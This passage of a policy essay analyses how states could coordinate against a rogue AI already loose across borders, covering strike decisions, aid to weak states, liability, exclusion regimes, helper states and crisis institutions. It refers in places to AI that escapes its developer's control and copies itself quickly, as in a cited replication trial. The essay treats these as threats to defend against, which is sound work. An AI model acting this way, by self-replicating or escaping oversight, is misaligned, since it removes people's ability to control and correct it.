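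The reply is weaker on mistaken strikes. Vague limits may make a state that is building an AI more careful, but they also leave each potential saboteur to judge when a rival has gone too far. Two powers in regular contact might manage this, but among nine or twenty, the state most alarmed by a rival's actions would decide whether to strike. The states' motives would differ too. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves suggest that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their models. The curse assumes that everyone means well, so states like this would add to the risk it predicts.

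Other strategists want to make a strike less tempting. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes mutual restraint, assurances and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also rely on resilience, because they think a country is less likely to be attacked if its AI industry could survive the attack.

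MAIM is aimed at projects that have not yet gone wrong, and it would do little against a rogue AI already at large. Bombing the data centre where the AI came from would not remove copies running elsewhere, and it might destroy the computers and kill the engineers most needed to produce a countermeasure. Preparing for MAIM could also make governments even more suspicious of another state's hunter AI.

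### Group judgement and its cost in time

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity. A party that could act for everyone, and wants what is best for everyone, should become less willing to act alone, by just enough to cancel out the unilateralist's curse. They describe several ways to do this.

The most obvious is for the parties to share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. This can take a long time, and they may still disagree. It might also be dangerous during an attack by a rogue AI. Players in one of the RAND exercises pointed out that the AI would probably have compromised much of the world's telecommunications, so governments could not rely on their usual channels.

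A state could instead correct its own estimate without talking to anyone. It would ask what to believe if it were the only one in favour of acting, since its decision matters most in that case. The others' restraint would then be evidence that its estimate was too high. In a model where estimates are as uncertain as the value of the action itself, Bostrom and colleagues find that a lone decision-maker should act on any estimate above zero. With two, each should wait for an estimate above 0.54, and with four, above 1. *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed* stresses that the curse therefore applies to parties who ignore their own fallibility, not to everyone who can act alone. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that real people could do the calculation well.

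The remaining option is to defer to a group decision while still disagreeing with it. With five decision-makers and the bell-curve errors described earlier, the chance of a mistaken action when V is −1 is 58 per cent if any one of them can act alone, but 3 per cent if a majority must agree.

However, voting works much less well if only a few states notice that the danger is real. Suppose that each of nine states has an independent 30 per cent chance of recognising a real rogue AI in time, and a 1 per cent chance of wrongly wanting to strike in a false alarm:

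| Who must agree | Real rogue AI: chance that they act | False alarm: chance of a mistaken strike |
|---|---|---|
| Any one state | 96% | 8.6% |
| Any two states | 80% | 0.3% |
| Five of the nine | 10% | about 1 in 80 million |

A majority vote almost eliminates mistaken strikes, but it would block a justified strike nine times out of ten. Requiring a second state to agree prevents most mistaken strikes and keeps most of the protection.

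An old objection to group decisions is that they can stifle people who are right, and *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* sides with those who act alone. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked secret documents about the Vietnam War although most of his colleagues with the same access would presumably have voted against it. They accept that much of what is now regarded as progress began with someone who defied the majority, but suspect that people remember the successes better than the failures. Choosing between acting alone and deferring to the group is harder with a rogue AI, because doing nothing could be as disastrous as a mistaken strike.

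The figures in the table also hold only if the states can agree instantly. If every day of delay halved the chance that a countermeasure would work, one day of talks would reduce the 80 per cent for two states to 40 per cent at most. Real consultations have taken much longer. American biologists agreed in mid-1974 to pause some kinds of genetic research until they could discuss the risks together, and they settled on guidelines in February 1975.

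Governments could save time by agreeing before a crisis on who may act. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that, without such an agreement, each party could imagine a vote and act only if it thinks a majority would be in favour. This needs no communication, but each government must guess what the others believe. A government with secret evidence of a rogue AI might correctly expect to lose the vote, even though the others would support action if they saw the evidence.

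## How can weak states be strengthened and capable ones induced to act?

Agreements made before a crisis can also raise p (a state's chance of containing the AI at home) or r (its chance of producing a working countermeasure). The better state to fund depends on whether every state must succeed (weakest-link) or only one (best-shot). Suppose one state has a 0.5 chance of containing the AI, another has a 0.8 chance, and there is enough money to raise either figure by 0.1. The chance that both succeed is 0.40, which rises to 0.48 if the weaker state is funded and to 0.45 if the stronger one is. If the same figures are instead the chances of producing a countermeasure, the chance that at least one state succeeds is 0.90. Funding the weaker state raises it to 0.92, and funding the stronger one raises it to 0.95.

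A weakest-link defence depends on getting help to the least capable states without leaving any out, while a best-shot defence needs a few capable states to do more than their own interests would justify. Lei, Tucker and Vesely (2007), in *Foreign aid and weakest-link international public goods*, point out that rich countries have a selfish reason to fund weakest-link goods in poor ones. With a best-shot good, rich countries may be better off doing the work themselves and sending less abroad.

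### Money or equipment

How much a rich state would give depends on the form of the aid. In the model that Lei and colleagues use, each of two states has welfare c¹⁻ᵃGᵃ. Here c is the wealth it has left for purposes other than protection, G is the level of protection in the less protected state, and a is the share of its wealth that it would spend on protection if only its own effort counted. A rich state therefore gains from giving money only if the poor one has less than a/(1 + a) of their combined wealth.

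For example, let a be a quarter, so that this limit is one fifth, and let the rich state have 90 units of wealth and the poor state 10. If each form of aid is the only one available, the rich state does best with these amounts:

| Aid | Amount given | Protection in each state | Rich state's remaining wealth | Poor state's remaining wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2.5 | 87.5 | 7.5 |
| Money | 10 | 5 | 75 | 15 |
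| Equipment and staff | 11.25 | 11.25 | 67.5 | 10 |

Giving the poor state money is an expensive way to buy protection here, because it spends three quarters of the money on other things. It can't do this with equipment and staff that are useful only for defence. When it receives them, it stops spending on its own protection, but the gift is large enough to more than make up for that. Both states prefer either form of aid to none, though the rich state would rather send equipment and the poor state would rather receive money.

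Theorists have disagreed about whether it is better to give money or equipment. In some models the choice makes no difference, because the poor country offsets a gift of equipment by cutting its own spending. According to Lei and colleagues, Vicary and Sandler's *Weakest-link public goods* (2002) showed that money can be better for both countries when they are equally efficient at producing the good.

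Lei and colleagues tested whether money or aid in kind produces more of a public good, using 140 students in New Zealand, most of whom could give only one form of aid. Each student kept the same partner for 30 rounds. Each pair started every round with 10 units of wealth, split 6.25 to 3.75 in some pairs and 8.25 to 1.75 in others. The researchers chose the payoffs so that theory predicted the same result for both forms of aid, but money produced more of the public good in the more equal pairs, and aid in kind produced more in the less equal ones. Donors who could choose preferred aid in kind under both splits, although it was not always in their interest.

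States resemble the very unequal pairs in the experiment, which favours sending weak states specialists and monitoring equipment. But a student's gift worked immediately, whereas a foreign team may need years to learn another country's networks.

Helping even one state can be worthwhile for everybody. *On the voluntary provision of “weakest‐link” public goods* (Barbieri and Malueg, 2019) found that when states are unsure of each other's costs, a fall in the costs that one of them is likely to face benefits them all.

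### Payments that hold an agreement together

Some states could do more but have too little to gain from it. In the earlier example based on Varian's model, one state valued a successful defence at 100 times the cost of a unit of effort and the other at 10 times. They reached a reliability of 0.90. Their combined payoff would be highest if both raised their effort from 2.3 to 4.0, for a reliability of 0.98. The first state would gain 6.5 units and the second would lose 0.9, so the second would refuse. If the first state paid the second between 0.9 and 6.5 units to raise its effort, both would be better off.

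Caparrós and Finus (2016), in *Public good agreements under the weakest-link technology*, show how this works with any number of states. Identical states need no agreement, as long as they settle on the best of their equilibria. When states differ, an agreement could help, but it fails without payments between them. Payments can make even an agreement that includes every state stable, because each member receives what it would get by leaving, plus a share of the surplus the agreement creates. Differences between states can then help, because the states that care most have a lot to gain by paying the others.

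### A duty of care

Liability law is another way to raise effort. Varian compares two rules for who pays when a system fails. One is strict liability, under which one party compensates the other however careful the paying party was. A party that expects full compensation gains nothing from its own effort, so it makes none. This does no harm where a single party can do the whole job, but under the weakest-link rule one party's lack of effort is enough to make the defence fail.

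Under a negligence rule, a court sets a standard of due care, and a party pays only if the system fails and its own effort was below the standard. Varian proves that if the court sets the standard at the level that is best for everyone, it is a Nash equilibrium for all parties to meet it. In the example, the standard would be an effort of 4.0. The second state would net 5.8 units by meeting it, but could expect to net less than 4 if it fell short, because it would risk owing the first state 100 units.

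Many other equilibria remain. Varian argues that a legal standard gives everyone a focal point, a choice that each party expects the others to make. The students in van Huyck's experiments had no such focal point. A published standard for monitoring data centres might give governments one, even if nobody enforced it.

Enforcement would be hard, since no court can reliably make a government pay, and the weakest states could not afford to. If the second state could pay at most 5 units, it would choose an effort of 2.7 and accept the risk, lowering reliability from 0.98 to 0.93. A court would also have to determine each state's effort, possibly after a disaster that left nobody able to sue. Negligence rules suit large AI companies better, because these companies have assets and keep records.

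### Shutting out states that fall short

The best-known model for pressing reluctant states to act is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. It forbids members to trade in those chemicals with countries outside the treaty, so a country that stayed out lost suppliers and customers. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined. Arce and Sandler doubt that treaties of this kind change much, and they count this one among several that mostly recorded what governments would have done anyway. The threat to outsiders was at least serious, because the first countries to ratify the treaty included the main producers and users of the chemicals.

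*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes something similar for AI. A new international organisation would certify whole jurisdictions instead of companies or projects. Members would ban imports of goods made using AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and could stop exporting specialised chips to them. A state might have to adopt both measures to be certified. The proposal borrows from the bodies that set standards for aviation and shipping, and from the Financial Action Task Force, which works against money laundering.

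Such a scheme needs the right founders. Suppose a state has 100 equally important trading partners, and certification would cost it as much as losing 20 of them. It will stay out while fewer than 20 belong and join once more than 20 do. Trager, Kreps and Harack suggest in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a summary of the plan, that a few major players could be enough to start. The obvious candidates, the United States and China, are not available at present. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) judge in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a Chatham House paper, that the United States sees no reason to bind its AI industry by treaty and that China cannot accept outside access to confidential model weights.

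The plan also leaves out AI that states build for military or intelligence purposes. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) reports that similar exemptions for defence and national security recur in the national rules it sampled, and that the rules for those fields are often secret. A state could therefore hold a valid certificate even if its weakest point were a military data centre that no inspector had seen.

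Exclusion works well in the laboratory. *Efficient Coordination in Weakest-Link Games* (Riedl, Rohde and Strobel, 2011) used van Huyck's payoffs but let players choose their partners. Two players interacted only if both agreed, and each player's earnings depended on how many partners they had and the lowest effort among those partners. In groups of eight, the lowest effort averaged 6.3 out of 7, compared with 2.9 in groups whose members could not choose.

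Players hardly ever shut out someone who had done at least as much as they had. They shut out their worst-performing partner 38 per cent of the time, and in about 70 per cent of those cases the excluded player then tried harder. Roughly half of the time, players who cut a link lost money at first.

In this game, though, exclusion also protects the players who impose it. Suppose seven players in a group of eight choose an effort level of 7 and the last chooses 1. Each of the seven earns 10 points if all eight interact, and 111 if the seven exclude the eighth. If the eighth player's low effort still counted against them after the exclusion, as it would with an AI that could cross the border anyway, they would earn 8.6 each. Exclusion would then be only a punishment, and the seven would earn slightly less than if they had tolerated the weak player.

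Riedl and colleagues consider the risk that a disease reaches a country by an indirect route. They think this is unlikely if careful countries keep contact only with each other. A digital border of that kind would have to be nearly perfect, because a single member that stayed connected to an excluded state would expose the rest.

Punishment alone may still change behaviour. The published version of the experiment, *Efficient coordination in weakest link games* (2016), reports that choosing partners improved results even when exclusion did the excluded player no material harm. Unlike a ban on importing goods, a ban on chip exports also has a direct effect. If a rogue AI needs a certain amount of computing power to be dangerous, an uncertified state with fewer chips is a less useful haven, even if its government never gives in.

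All this assumes the weak state could do better if it wanted to. Most of the last countries with smallpox were willing to eliminate it but needed help. Excluding a state like that would take away money and equipment it needs to improve. Trade penalties make more sense against a government that profits from the AI's presence.

### Acting inside another state

Where a state cannot or will not remove the AI, a more capable one might do it instead. Police have done this with ordinary malware. In January 2021, police forces from several countries took over the servers that controlled Emotet, a program criminals used to get into other people's computers. They used those servers to send infected machines in many countries an update that removed it. In January 2025, the US Justice Department announced that the FBI had removed PlugX, a spying tool, from more than 4,000 computers by sending it a command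 to delete itself. French police had already used the same method. The FBI acted under warrants from a US court and only on computers in the United States.

Neither operation relied on the machines' owners, whose neglect had let Conficker persist for years. But both malware programs followed commands from whoever controlled their servers. A rogue AI probably wouldn't follow anyone's commands, so removing it would take something closer to Vermeer's hunter AI.

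Suppose p is 0.99 and one capable state has such a tool, which lets it step in wherever a government has failed and contain the AI there 90 per cent of the time. Each state's risk of failure falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, and the chance of containing the AI in all 193 states rises from 0.14 to 0.82. With two such helpers that succeed or fail independently, the chance is 0.98.

The outcome in the weak state now depends on the best helper, so the weakest-link problem has become a best-shot problem. Extra capable states then improve containment as well as the search for a countermeasure. Aid in kind achieves part of this shift. Caparrós and Finus note that it in effect replaces the minimum with a sum, because the donor's effort adds to the recipient's.

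A government that lets the helper in gives up some sovereignty, because foreign agents gain the power to alter or delete software in its banks, hospitals and ministries. They could also copy secrets or shut down services by mistake, and they would not have to answer to local voters. Some governments would refuse. If 19 of the 193 did, the world's chance of success with two helpers would fall from 0.98 to 0.81, and most of the remaining risk would lie in the states that had refused.

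A helper that entered those states without permission would risk a conflict. Governments could reduce that risk by consenting in advance to narrow help. For example, the helper could agree to remove only software that both sides had identified, and to let local officials watch. The PlugX operation suggests that many states would insist on at least that much, because American officials had a working command but used it only on American machines.

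### Getting a capable state to act

For a best-shot good, the simplest remedy is for other states to share the cost. In an earlier example, states acting for themselves stopped at 22 attempts, although 72 would have been best for all 193 together. If all 193 split the cost of each attempt equally, each would want 72, because it would weigh its own benefit against one 193rd of the cost.

A small group of states can sometimes fund a countermeasure that none of them would fund alone. If it costs a fiftieth of what it would be worth to each state in an emergency, and the chance of an emergency is 1 in 100, the cost is twice a single state's expected benefit, so no state would prepare alone. Three states splitting the cost would each pay two thirds of their expected benefit, so they would go ahead, and the rest of the world would be protected for free.

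Arce and Sandler find that small clubs suit better-shot goods but not weaker-link ones. In their three-country example of a better-shot good, the total payoff is 22 when two countries contribute fully and the third does nothing, and 21 when all three contribute fully, so requiring everyone to take part would be fair but wasteful.

Liability also works differently where one party can do the whole job. Varian shows that the fine for failure should then fall on the party that could have prevented it most cheaply, and should equal the losses of all the others. For a rogue AI, that would mean making one of the two leading AI powers liable for the whole world's losses, which neither would accept. A large reward for success would give the same incentive, and other countries could fund it together.

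States can also agree in advance which of them will respond. Arce and Sandler compare this to the rule in many American states that a driver at a crossroads gives way to the car on the right. Drivers don't know beforehand who will have to wait, so they can all accept the rule. International peacekeeping works in a similar way. Australia and its neighbours tend to send troops to crises in the Pacific, and NATO members to crises in Europe. States can agree on such a division before they know where the next crisis will be.

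Such a rule would remove the main difficulty in the volunteer's dilemma. Without it, ten similar states facing a cost of a tenth of the benefit had a 7.7 per cent chance that nobody would act. If the rule picks one state and the others wait, somebody always acts, because the chosen state knows that nobody else will step in and has no reason to refuse. If the benefit is 10 and each state is equally likely to be chosen, a state's expected payoff rises from 9 to 9.9.

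The rule would need a list of substitutes, because an attempt to stop a rogue AI could easily fail. If each attempt has an independent 0.3 chance of working, the chance of success is 0.3 with one named state and 0.66 with three. Location may also be a poor way to choose the first responder. If the rule named the country where the AI was developed, that would nearly always be the United States or China, and neither would see the rule as a lottery.

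The order in which states commit also affects reliability. In the earlier example of two states that would each act alone but would rather wait, reliability is 0.98 if the keener state commits first to doing nothing, and 0.99 if the less keen state does. Varian therefore advises letting the party with the least to gain commit first. The difference is small here but grows as the states' interests diverge.

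Finally, the state that develops a countermeasure has to share it. It may not do so, even if the countermeasure has to work everywhere and keeping it back would leave the state itself in danger. Wilkinson and colleagues write that in the Covid-19 pandemic, governments put national interests first in distributing vaccines, despite a clear common interest in controlling the disease. Commitments on fair access in the Pandemic Agreement that followed are missing or not binding. A hunter AI would be harder to share than a vaccine, because it would also be a powerful weapon and would show rivals how its maker breaks into computers.

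### What exists in late 2026

The national AI safety and security institutes have an international network. Wilkinson and colleagues report that its members test models together and have agreements with leading companies that give them access other public bodies lack. This testing and access probably help capable states prepare a countermeasure, but the network does not designate who would respond and does little for countries without an institute.

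Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to give the institutes a formal role in crises, along with rapid-response teams that can work across borders. Teams like these could support a responder and help governments that cannot cope. The paper suggests starting with allies that already share intelligence, which is realistic but would leave the weakest states until last.

Laws on reporting incidents come closer to raising the minimum, since a government cannot contain an AI it has not noticed. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), a commentary from the Geneva security institute GCSP, describes several. California requires companies to report critical safety incidents, including thefts of model weights and losses of control. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives companies about 72 hours to report, and Chinese frameworks also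 call for rapid reports.

A 72-hour deadline would have been a great improvement in the Medicare case, where OpenAI took about four weeks to tell the Australian government after recording the breach. Even 72 hours is slow compared with the replication trial by Air and colleagues, in which each new copy took less than an hour. And a report to officials in California or New York helps a foreign government only if somebody passes it on.

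GCSP also mentions a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists and other rogue actors. The US Treasury secretary said in May that the United States and China would set it up. The protocol would address human misuse, but it would not strengthen weak states against an AI that had already escaped or commit anyone to stopping one.

Crisis protocols are mostly still proposals. Wilkinson and colleagues argue that binding agreement on AI may be possible only after a disaster, so governments should have texts ready to sign. As a precedent, American officials had fully drafted an amendment extending the Montreal Protocol to another group of chemicals years before governments adopted a version of it in 2016. The paper also proposes regional crisis centres and shared investigation facilities, which would raise the minimum level of defence because low-capacity states could rely on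 them. The emergency back channels it suggests would neither strengthen weak states nor induce capable ones to act, but they could prevent a mistaken strike.

The companies' own safety policies have a similar gap. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, finds that they concentrate on preventing accidents and neglect how organisations would respond together if prevention failed. One case they omit is a model that copies itself out of its developer's control but cannot improve itself, which leaves everyone unsure how dangerous it is. Mengesha partly attributes this neglect to free riding.

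Mengesha proposes a public registry of response plans. AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each state what they would do in a given scenario, what would trigger that response and what resources they had set aside. Some might post a bond and lose it if they failed to act. The registry could reveal in advance that everyone was counting on somebody else, which players in the volunteer's dilemma cannot see. It would therefore help ensure that someone responds, and could also raise the minimum level of defence if it covered enough countries. The registry does not exist yet, and governments might refuse to file their most important plans.

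The most ambitious proposals would give several states joint official power to halt AI projects, whereas Mutual Assured AI Malfunction relies on rivals sabotaging each other. In one version, an international organisation would keep most of the world's most powerful AI computing at a few secure sites, and member states would each have their own means of monitoring and stopping the work.

The effect would depend on how many members had to agree. As with the nine states deciding on a strike, requiring a second member to agree would prevent most mistakes and keep most of the protection. If every member had to agree, they would almost never stop anything, because they could not act until the slowest member agreed.

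With a two-member rule, the plan would support a responder better than anything that exists now. It would also raise the minimum level of defence inside the sites, by replacing many uneven systems of controls with one strong one, but it would not cover a copy of the AI running on sixteen chips elsewhere.
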